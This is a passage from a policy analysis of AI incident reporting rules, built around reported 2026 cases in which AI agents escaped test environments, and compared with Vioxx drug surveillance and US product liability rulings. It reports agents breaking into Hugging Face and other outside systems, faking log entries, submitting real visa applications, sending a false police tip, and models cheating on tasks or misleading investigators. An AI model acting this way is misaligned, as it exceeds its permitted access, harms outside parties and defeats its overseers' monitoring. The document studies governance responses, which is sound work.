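Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face breach reportable but doubt that the definition will cover future incidents. Fischer and Presta, who cite their article, see the lack of harm as the problem. The breach killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably involved neither a breach of fundamental rights nor serious harm to property. Anyone who thinks the definition applies has to show one of these harms. They could argue that a compromised computer network is damaged property, or that exposing personal data infringes the right to data protection. Both arguments depend on what the agents reached, so an equally alarming escape that reached only public data might not count.

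The Commission's guidance resolves some of the doubt. Fischer and Presta note that it includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, though it is not binding. The code of practice also lists such breaches and sets a five-day deadline for a first report. If that period began on 20 July, a developer following the code would have reported this breach by 25 July. The Commission's draft guidance on the wording of the definition is less helpful because, according to Freshfields, another law firm, it covers only the separate duty for high-risk AI systems.

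The Act also may not have applied to the test. It exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that nobody is sure how this rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI could argue that it never intended a real-world test. That argument is stronger for the research prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to a commercial model family.

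These doubts had little effect here, because OpenAI came forward and the AI Office followed up with formal requests. They will matter more if a company keeps quiet. The unclear threshold already makes it hard to say whether OpenAI broke the rules by not filing a formal report on the RubyGems incident that Euractiv covered.

### Incidents found by looking back

The Hugging Face breach led to the discovery or disclosure of others. By 28 July OpenAI's review had found that the agents had entered four accounts on four services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. Anthropic announced in July that Claude models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed case from May, in which agents had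 hijacked a German website. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

Some of these incidents involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

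Three of the cases show where the time went between an event and its disclosure:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | About a month before it told the government | September |
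| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police | July | Late September | Early October |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and did so through a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would address this kind of delay. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the EU's code already accepts an incomplete first report.

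In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay of more than two months came before Anthropic knew anything. A 72-hour deadline would not have started until late September, so it would have shortened the delay by a few days at most. Only better monitoring or an earlier search of Anthropic's records could have shortened the rest.

Such a search depends on logs. On 5 July OpenAI preserved the compromised server's storage, which probably helped its investigators date the first file that agents had written there to 20 April. Agents can also fake log entries, as these agents did, so investigators need copies that the agents cannot alter. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours from a record of more than 17,000 events, a task it would normally have expected to take days. AI is therefore making old logs faster to read, so failing to read them is becoming harder to excuse.

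A victim's logs may show what an agent did but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face could describe the intruder in detail but could not name the model. If OpenAI had deleted its records or never looked at them, the source might have remained unknown. Reliable attribution would require a mark or record that links an agent's activity to the company running it, and that persists when the agent goes where it is not supposed to.

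Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifically requires developers to search old test records when a new kind of failure comes to light. The code requires them to look for incidents, but the sources it lists, such as police reports and social media, are mostly outside the company. A duty to search old records could be fairly narrow. When any developer discloses a new type of incident, the others would have a fixed time to search their stored logs for the same pattern and report what they found and how far back the logs go. Someone could then check a company's claim that it found nothing.

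Without such a duty, the companies that look hardest for failures appear the most dangerous. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. In July KQED pointed out that other developers' silence did not show that their models had stayed within bounds.

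### Near misses and the GovAI proposals

The most direct way to get earlier warnings is to require reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, along with events that caused harm. The events of 27 June and 5 July would probably qualify.

US federal agencies draw the line differently. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on training and testing advanced agents. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A developer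 can apply both definitions before knowing whether anyone was harmed. Under them, the unauthorised internet access in May was already an incident, and the failed attempt on 8 May was probably a near miss.

If California had required a report on the June alert, the state's 15-day period would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the breach. A 72-hour period would have ended on 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face. A report would not necessarily have prevented the attack, since the Office of Emergency Services cannot test a model or stop an evaluation. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing and send it to the state, and a senior person would probably have read it first.

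GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance. Most of its recommendations correspond to a particular gap in the Hugging Face case:

| GovAI's recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | OpenAI might have had to report the events of 27 June or 5 July |
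| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Lawyers would have had less reason to argue about whether the test was exempt |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Someone outside OpenAI could have examined how it handled the warnings |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI's agents before 20 July |
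| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators would not have had to depend on what each company chose to keep |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from admitting what its staff saw in May and June |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Someone could have checked the repairs of 5 and 6 July, and other developers could have learned from them |

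The third recommendation would improve on the EU's rules as well as California's. GovAI points out that the EU requires neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Such sharing would have been useful within days, because OpenAI's agents were on the internet again by 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

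OpenAI published its own proposals for SB 53 on 21 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training. According to Engadget, the proposals would require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Developers would also have to strengthen their security throughout a model's development so that models cannot get around internal controls.

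The proposal for monitoring is more demanding than a reporting deadline because it would require developers to look for incidents. Its definition also covers some near misses, because it includes the word "could". But the definition fits the Hugging Face breach much better than it fits some of the other incidents. A false police tip doesn't bypass security controls, and an incomplete visa application doesn't reveal anyone's confidential information. The notes that agents left on OpenAI's own server might not count either, although they were among the earliest signs of trouble. The federal definition of a control incident covers more of these cases.

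OpenAI also has commercial reasons to favour stricter rules. An expert told Fortune that the request might hinder competitors and help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it supports safety. Large developers can afford round-the-clock monitoring more easily than small ones. This is a reason to adjust the duty to a company's size, but not to let small companies run dangerous tests without monitoring.

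### The costs of reporting more

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to collect reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, and about 1,200 agents found the message board in the Hugging Face case. If every attempt to get around a restriction required its own report, a small state office would receive far more reports than it could read and could miss a serious warning.

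Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the number and burden of reports. Companies could report most events periodically, grouping similar ones, and send urgent reports only on the most severe. If a full report would distract staff from containing an incident, the company could send a short notice first. Regulators could stop requiring reports on a type of event once they understood it well. A periodic report should still give the number of attempts, how many succeeded and whether either figure is rising, since a sudden increase may matter more than any single case.

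A duty to report findings can also discourage testing, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments. The same reasoning applies to monitoring and preserving logs.

Legal risk is the hardest deterrent to disclosure to remove. A useful report explains what failed, who noticed and when, and Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same details. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible. GovAI's safe harbours are meant to counter this, but if they are too generous, a company could escape responsibility for an incident by being the first to describe it. A narrower version would stop others from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and testimony. Investigators would get a candid account, and an injured company such as Hugging Face could still sue.

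## Vioxx and the monitoring of medicines after approval

American drug makers face much stricter reporting rules than SB 53 sets for AI developers. They must report serious suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within days, even if no one yet knows whether the drug caused them. These rules are part of post-market surveillance, the organised collection of evidence about a product's harms after it goes on sale.

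The system's best-known failure involved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Merck withdrew Vioxx after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Another trial had pointed to the same danger more than four years earlier.

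### The first signal and Merck's explanation

Older anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx selectively blocks COX-2, so Merck hoped it would spare the stomach. The heart was a concern from the start, because Vioxx lowers the level of a substance that counteracts clotting without blocking COX-1, which helps blood to clot.

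When the FDA approved Vioxx, it had safety data on about 5,000 patients. It later wrote in *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) that these data showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke. But in testimony published in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty noted that in early trials 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx (0.74%) had a cardiovascular event, compared with one patient on placebo (0.24%). One event is too few for a firm comparison, and the FDA's own medical officer had written before approval that a larger database would be needed to answer the question of cardiovascular risk.

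*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported the results of the larger trial, VIGOR, in November 2000. It found that Vioxx more than halved the rate of ulcers, bleeding and similar events, from 4.5 per 100 patient-years with naproxen to 2.1. It also reported that heart attacks were less common with naproxen, at 0.1% of patients against 0.4% with Vioxx. The paper could have described the same figures as a fourfold increase with Vioxx.

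Without a placebo group, VIGOR could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, naproxen prevented them, or both. Merck told an FDA advisory committee in February 2001 that naproxen's protective effect explained the whole difference in heart attacks, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to drug safety. The FDA's reviewer could not entirely dismiss this explanation but doubted that naproxen's effect was the only cause.

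The final heart attack counts support the reviewer. There were 20 heart attacks with Vioxx and four with naproxen, in groups of almost equal size. Psaty testified that in 1996 Merck's scientists had estimated aspirin's protective effect at 25% to 30%. If naproxen were equally protective and Vioxx were harmless, four heart attacks in the naproxen group would correspond to five or six in the Vioxx group. For Merck's explanation to account for all 20, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks.

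OpenAI's staff had a similarly convenient explanation for the alert on 27 June 2026, since they expected models in a hacking test to hack. A company with a harmless explanation for a warning sign can also disclose the more serious one and state what evidence would show which is right. For Vioxx, that evidence was a long trial against placebo.

### The missing heart attacks and the slow label

The VIGOR paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) explained that they and their fellow editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* had noticed the omitted cases in 2001, but had assumed that the authors learned of them too late to include them. A memorandum revealed in litigation showed that at least two authors knew by 5 July 2000, four and a half months before publication. Someone had also deleted other cardiovascular data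 from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

All three patients belonged to the group with no medical reason to take aspirin. The paper had reported no significant difference in heart attacks for this group, which suggested that the danger was confined to people who should have been taking aspirin. Adding the missing cases raised the group's count of heart attacks with Vioxx from nine to 12, against four with naproxen. The numbers were still too small to be conclusive, but they no longer supported such a reassuring distinction between the two groups.

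Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date it had set in advance. In a second editorial in 2006, the editors objected that the cut-off for heart problems came a month before the one for stomach problems. As a result, the trial counted evidence of Vioxx's benefit for a month longer than evidence of its harm.

Berman (2021) uses Merck's internal emails to argue that its scientists knew of the increased risk. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Merck spokesman Heinley (2006) called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" and described the company's marketing as balanced. But in 2001 the FDA had sent Merck a warning letter for misrepresenting the drug's safety in its marketing, as reported in *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib* (Josefson, 2001).

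Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, but the label did not change until April 2002. The new information appeared under "Precautions" rather than in the more prominent "Warnings" section. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the Senate Finance Committee that the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

The trial that ended sales had a different purpose. In APPROVe, investigators gave Vioxx or a placebo to people who had had bowel polyps removed, to see whether the drug stopped the polyps from returning. Its safety board recommended stopping in September 2004, about two months before the planned end. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported the heart results:

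| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | 2,586 with a history of bowel polyps |
| Daily dose of Vioxx | 50 mg, twice the approved long-term maximum | 25 mg |
| Comparison | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Typical time in the trial | 9 months | About 2.5 years |
| Heart attacks, Vioxx against comparison | 20 against 4 | 21 against 9 |

Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the extra risk from Vioxx became apparent only after 18 months. According to BTW Media, a later correction did not change the overall excess risk but limited what could be concluded about when it began. The timing matters because a risk that started only after 18 months would have been safe to ignore in short-term users.

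Estimates of the total harm vary widely. Most are extrapolations, because nobody can tell which of a drug's users would have had a heart attack anyway.

| Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US | Graham's study of patients in a California health plan |
| 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases in the US, of which 30–40% were probably fatal | Graham's calculation from the risks in VIGOR and APPROVe |
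| About 100,000 extra heart attacks and 10,000 deaths in the US | *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* |
| Up to 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide | *Early Identification*, from 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients and 80 million users |

The worldwide figure is probably much too high, because it applies to every user the excess risk seen in trial patients who took Vioxx for years. Graham's larger range implies between 26,000 and 56,000 American deaths, several times the 10,000 in the third row. Even by the smallest estimate, a drug that had passed its pre-approval trials did very great harm.

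### Why tests miss rare failures

If *n* patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate of that reaction may still be as high as about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three".

Suppose a drug causes a reaction in each patient independently with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no cases in a trial of *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one case, so if the trial finds none, the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 5,000 patients, the limit is about one in 1,667. If 20 million people then took the drug, up to 12,000 could have the reaction.

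The rule works for reactions that almost never happen without the drug. Heart attacks are common, so investigators must show that users have more of them than non-users. In APPROVe, serious clotting events, which include heart attacks and most strokes, occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years with Vioxx and 0.78 with placebo. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 3,400 patient-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. APPROVe had just over 3,000 in each. Thousands of patients taking Vioxx for a few weeks or months would not have provided enough data to settle the question.

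The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a model gives lethal advice once in a million conversations. A developer that tests 100,000 conversations has only a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure at all, but it will occur about 1,000 times in the next billion conversations. At 95% confidence, a clean result in 100,000 tests is consistent with up to 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. To rule out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence, the developer would need three million clean tests.

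These figures assume that the tests resemble real use. For the model that Dubiński's team fine-tuned on fish recipes, 800 clean answers give an upper limit of about 0.4% on the failure rate, but only for the standard questions. The rate was far higher when the questions had a fishing theme.

Testers who know where to look can do much better than random sampling. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary conversations may occur once in ten conversations on a particular subject. Adversarial testing relies on this, but it cannot establish how often the failure will happen in ordinary use, which requires evidence from after release.

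### How the American system collects evidence

A drug's label describes its known risks to doctors. Federal rules require the maker to add a warning about a significant hazard as soon as there is reasonable evidence, even without proof, that the drug causes it. Most label changes need the FDA's approval first, but a maker can strengthen a warning based on newly acquired information while the FDA reviews the change.

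New evidence often begins with a report of a single case. Under a regulation known as 21 CFR 314.80, a maker that learns of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days:

- A serious reaction is one that causes death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or that needs treatment to prevent one of these.
- An unexpected reaction is one that the current label does not list, or that is more severe or specific than the label describes.

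The maker must generally report a case that a doctor or patient brings to it, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible. It must report a case from its own studies only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause. Filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm. Other reactions go into periodic reports, every three months for the first three years after approval and yearly after that.

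California's deadline for AI developers is also 15 days, but it starts only when a developer discovers an incident that meets a demanding legal definition. A drug maker's deadline starts when it learns that someone who took its product fell seriously ill in a way the label does not mention. The drug maker must also review information from any source, including scientific papers, so it cannot avoid the duty by ignoring the reports it receives.

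Doctors and patients can report directly to the FDA through MedWatch, but they do not have to. All these reports enter an adverse event database, where analysts look for reactions that are reported unusually often with one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. If heart attacks make up 3% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all others, the ratio is 3. A high ratio gives the FDA a reason to investigate, but publicity or the kind of patient who takes the drug may also raise it.

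After Vioxx, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which gave the FDA new powers and required it to build a system for searching the health records of at least 100 million patients. That system became Sentinel. Insurers and health organisations keep their own data, run the FDA's queries on it and return summaries. The FDA can compare users of a drug with similar people who do not take it, without waiting for anyone to suspect that the drug causes harm.

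The Act also lets the FDA require new studies after approval when it sees signs of a serious risk, but only if it first finds that case reports and Sentinel will not be enough. If new safety information belongs on the label, the maker has 30 days to propose a change or explain its refusal. Talks and a formal order can follow. The whole process should normally take about three months, compared with 22 months for the Vioxx label.

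The Act's fines are small for a company of Merck's size. The Act capped the penalty for a continuing violation at $10 million per proceeding, about a day and a half of Vioxx's 2003 sales of $2.5 billion. BTW Media reports that Merck settled patients' lawsuits for far more, $4.85 billion, without admitting fault or that Vioxx had caused the injuries.

### Who must keep the label current

FDA approval does not end a maker's responsibility for its warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Diana Levine, a musician who lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and the drug entered an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not rule out the riskier injection method the clinic used. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable under state law for a label the FDA had approved.

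The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that "the manufacturer bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". Wyeth could have escaped liability on this ground only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. The Court noted at least 20 earlier cases in which an injection of Phenergan had led to gangrene and amputation. Wyeth could have analysed these cases as they accumulated and strengthened the warning on its own. A new analysis of old reports can therefore count as new information, so a company takes a risk if it files reports without studying them together.

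*Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019) concerned thigh-bone fractures in people taking Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug. The Court held that "clear evidence" requires the maker to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA replied that it would not approve the warning. A company that withholds some of its data from the FDA loses the defence. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the maker has met this test. Neither ruling settles whether a maker must pay for a side effect that nobody could have known about.

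SB 53 does not expressly require AI developers to keep a system card current. If rules like these had applied to the hypothetical model whose dangerous ability a researcher discovered six months after release, the finding would probably have counted as newly acquired information, and the company would have had to revise its card once there was reasonable evidence.

### How much the system misses

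Most side effects never reach the database. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Across that range, a hundred reports could represent between about 560 and 5,000 reactions. The much more recent *Early Identification* still puts under-reporting of serious reactions above 90%.

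The reports also do not show how many people took the drug, so analysts cannot calculate a rate from them. Forty reports about a drug with a million users may be less worrying than ten about a drug with 20,000. Side effects that are also common illnesses are especially hard to detect this way, because a doctor who sees a heart attack in a 65-year-old with arthritis has little reason to suspect the painkiller. Psaty considered MedWatch inadequate for studying the link between Vioxx and heart attacks.

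Hospital records might have revealed the danger of Vioxx sooner. *The Tell-Tale Heart* examined admissions to two Boston hospitals from 1997 to 2006 and found an unusually high rate of heart attacks in January 2000, eight months after the drug went on sale. The threshold for an unusual rate was two standard deviations, which chance alone would cross two or three times over that many months. The more persuasive evidence is that admissions rose and fell with prescriptions, and that the excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal. But the researchers already knew which drug and which illness to look for, while a monitoring system in 2000 would have had to check thousands of combinations of drugs and illnesses.

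Follow-up studies are often late as well. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) tracked 614 studies that the FDA had requested in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, about a fifth had not started and only a little over half were complete. A company already selling a product has little commercial reason to hurry a study that could end its sales.

### Models that change after testing

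A Vioxx tablet contained the same active ingredient in 2004 as in 1999, so evidence about one batch applied to the next. An AI developer, however, can change a model, its instructions or its safety filters overnight and keep the same product name.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the interface through which other software uses a model. Seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named a fixed version of the model it had tested, and even Anthropic reported some results as the highest score across several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published evaluation. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the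 evidence behind it.

This makes incident reports much less useful. If 50 users report the same dangerous answer over three months, an investigator needs to know whether they were all using the same system. The problem seems fixable. Replicate, which hosts models, gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents, so a tester can later check that nothing has changed.

Withdrawing an AI model is also less complete than withdrawing a drug. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, it recalled supplies from pharmacies. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service kept listing Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. Anthropic was retiring an old product rather than a dangerous one, but a model with a newly found fault could remain available in the same way. Copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may never disappear.

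Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for new duties. A large change in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as a safety filter would require a public log entry. Developers could tune their models to the fixed prompts, so some would have to stay secret. Outsiders would also need permission to run these checks, and six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

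### Misuse, missing prescribers and usage logs

Drug monitoring depends on patients and doctors wanting to report harm, but someone who uses a model to write malicious software wants to hide the misuse. Reports from the public will therefore reveal accidents better than attacks. Misuse also has no stable rate to estimate, because one person can discover a technique and thousands can copy it the next day.

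Most AI users have no equivalent of a prescriber, who reads the warnings, knows the patient and may notice when something goes wrong. A hospital or bank that builds a service on a model could do part of this work, but a person asking a chatbot for advice at home has nobody to do it. This matters less than it seems to, given how little doctors changed their prescribing after the Vioxx label was revised.

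Harm from AI, like a heart attack in a patient taking Vioxx, can be hard to attribute because it might have happened anyway. Someone who loses money after taking a chatbot's advice might have made the same decision without it. A drug maker cannot rerun a patient's treatment under identical conditions, but an AI developer can at least give the same model the same conversation 1,000 times and count how often the bad advice recurs, provided that it has kept that version and its settings.

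Developers also often have the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate, which drug regulators lack. A company that runs its own model knows how many conversations took place and may have stored many of them. Suppose it searches a billion conversations for a failure that occurs once in a million, using a classifier that catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 1,000. It will find 990 of the 1,000 failures, along with about a million false alarms. If it then checks the flagged conversations with a second classifier that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 980 failures and 1,000 false alarms will remain, few enough for a small team to read.

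However, a classifier finds only what it is designed to recognise, and a log ends when the user closes the window, so the developer may see the advice but not an injury that results from it. Some business customers do not let developers store their data, and users have good reasons not to want strangers reading their conversations. Sentinel's design suggests a compromise in which developers would keep the logs, run a regulator's queries on them and return only totals. The regulator could then compare companies without collecting anyone's conversations, though it would need some way to check that the companies had run the queries honestly.

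### Whether existing rules take effect

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the public AI Incident Database for signs of post-market surveillance. In 77.1% of cases, it found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 of the EU's AI Act. Of the cases where the duty to report serious incidents would have been relevant, 82.9% showed no sign of a report. Companies withdrew or suspended the system in 57.5% of all cases, but mostly after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

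These figures do not measure how often companies broke the law. Articles 72 and 73 cover high-risk systems and did not apply before August 2026 at the earliest. The coding relied largely on keywords in public accounts, which may not mention monitoring that did take place. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence is different from a breach. They also excluded deliberate misuse.

Only 24 of the incidents, or 5%, came to light through internal monitoring. Of these, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. Most of this gap probably comes from the method, because the coders judged monitoring partly by how an incident was detected. The 5% figure is more informative. Outsiders are nearly always the first to notice failures that the public hears about, although companies also find and fix problems that never reach a public database.

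*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, October 2026) argues that New York's RAISE Act collects reports from too few sources. The law identifies frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them, which does not indicate how much freedom an AI agent has or which tools it can use. Developers of open-weight models cannot see most incidents involving those models, so Matias and Zhang want reports from every company in the supply chain. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No frontier developer could detect such a worm from its own logs.

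Matias and Zhang also want common standards for reports and investigations, cheaper ways to file, and strong rules on conflicts of interest, because the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Drugs can have confusing effects, but unlike AI models, they don't respond to being studied. Matias and Zhang warn that training by reward can encourage models to mislead investigators, and that there is no reliable way to prevent this.

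Wider reporting brings in more reports, which can be hard to combine. Analysts can use the huge number of reports that drug makers send the FDA because each one identifies a product and a reaction in a standard form. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's reporting system will be open to the public as well as developers. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The model's version is not required, so reports would be hard to combine if developers updated a model without announcing it.

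## American rulings on dangers nobody could have known

The US Supreme Court's rulings on drug labels do not settle who pays when a product injures someone in a way that no scientist could have predicted at the time of sale. State law mostly governs that question, and New Jersey's highest court answered it in two different ways in just over two years.

### Asbestos and the defence New Jersey refused

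*Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982) combined six lawsuits against companies that made or distributed asbestos products. The plaintiffs were pipefitters, power company employees and other workers, or their surviving relatives. Some of the workers may have first breathed asbestos dust in the 1930s, but asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and mesothelioma (a rare cancer) appear only long after exposure. The plaintiffs said the products had carried no warning before the 1960s.

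The companies replied that until the 1960s American doctors thought asbestos endangered only textile mill workers, who breathed far more of the dust. Lawyers call this a "state of the art" defence, which in American product cases means that the science of the day could not have revealed the danger. The EU's AI Act uses the phrase differently, to describe how hard a developer must search.

The companies' account was doubtful, since a federal judge in Texas had concluded that the industry could be said to know of the danger by the mid-1930s. But the New Jersey court assumed the account was true so that it could decide whether the companies' ignorance mattered. The court held unanimously that their ignorance did not matter, and barred them from using the defence.

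The court relied on the difference between negligence, which depends on whether the company behaved reasonably, and strict liability, which depends on whether the product was reasonably safe. In strict liability cases, New Jersey's courts already treated the maker as if it had known of the danger, which the court admitted was a legal fiction. The court reasoned that asbestos without a warning was less safe than asbestos with one, whatever the maker knew, just as a car is less safe without seat belts. It also borrowed the legal scholar Page Keeton's argument that if a company must pay for a danger only a genius could have discovered, it should also pay for an equally great danger that nobody could have discovered.

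The court expected that makers could insure themselves and include the cost in their prices, so that the people who profited from asbestos or used it would pay for the injuries. It also expected companies to do more safety research. Scientific knowledge of a danger depends partly on how much the industry has spent on studying it, so an industry that neglects research should not benefit from the resulting ignorance. AI developers also influence what is known about their products, because they employ many of the people who study how models fail and control access to the most capable models.

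Finally, courts could avoid trials about the history of science. Deciding what a company could have known in 1940, for example, would require experts to speculate about what the available tests would have shown, and perhaps to estimate what scientists would have known if the industry had spent enough on research in earlier years. The court doubted that jurors would even understand the question.

Many legal scholars criticised the ruling, one of them in an article called "Requiring Omniscience". The companies had argued that nobody can include an unpredicted danger in a product's price, so the public would pay through higher insurance premiums. The court saw "some truth" in this but preferred having the public pay to leaving the cost with the victims.

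The ruling also did not keep evidence of past scientific knowledge out of every trial. Schachtman's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand* describes a later New Jersey case in which the plaintiff wanted punitive damages, which depend on how badly a company behaved. The plaintiff therefore gave up the advantage of *Beshada* and presented evidence of what the manufacturer had known. The jury found for the manufacturer.

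### The antibiotic that stained children's teeth

Carol Ann Feldman has grey teeth because she took a tetracycline antibiotic as a small child. Her father, a doctor and pharmacist, testified that he gave her Declomycin, made by Lederle Laboratories, about seven or more times between the autumn of 1960 and the end of 1963. Lederle disputed that Declomycin was the drug responsible, and said that in any case it had not known of the side effect. The evidence in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) shows how gradually such knowledge can develop:

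| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1956–1958 | Researchers reported that tetracycline accumulated in the growing bones and teeth of mice and made rodents' teeth fluoresce |
| 1959 | Lederle began selling Declomycin. An article reported dark staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses of tetracycline |
| October 1961 | A study found that tetracycline harmed the developing teeth of young laboratory animals |
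| November 1962 | Lederle proposed to the FDA a warning for all its tetracyclines |
| February–April 1963 | The FDA supported the warning for other tetracyclines but saw almost no clinical evidence against Declomycin |
| During 1963 | Eight doctors complained to Lederle that Declomycin was staining teeth |
| December 1963 | Lederle added the warning to Declomycin |

Feldman's expert thought Lederle should have started investigating in 1956, three years before Declomycin went on sale. Lederle's expert answered that the early reports concerned seriously ill children on massive doses, and that only controlled studies could have settled the matter. The court in *Beshada* had hoped to avoid this kind of dispute between experts.

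This time the court held that a maker must warn of dangers it knew about or should have known about from reasonably available information. It wrote, "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing."

But in *Feldman*, the court made the manufacturer prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available. In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company should have known. The court shifted the burden because the manufacturer is the expert, often runs its own tests, and profits from the sale. This could decide a case against an AI developer, because if the developer had kept no record of its tests, the gap would count against it rather than the injured user.

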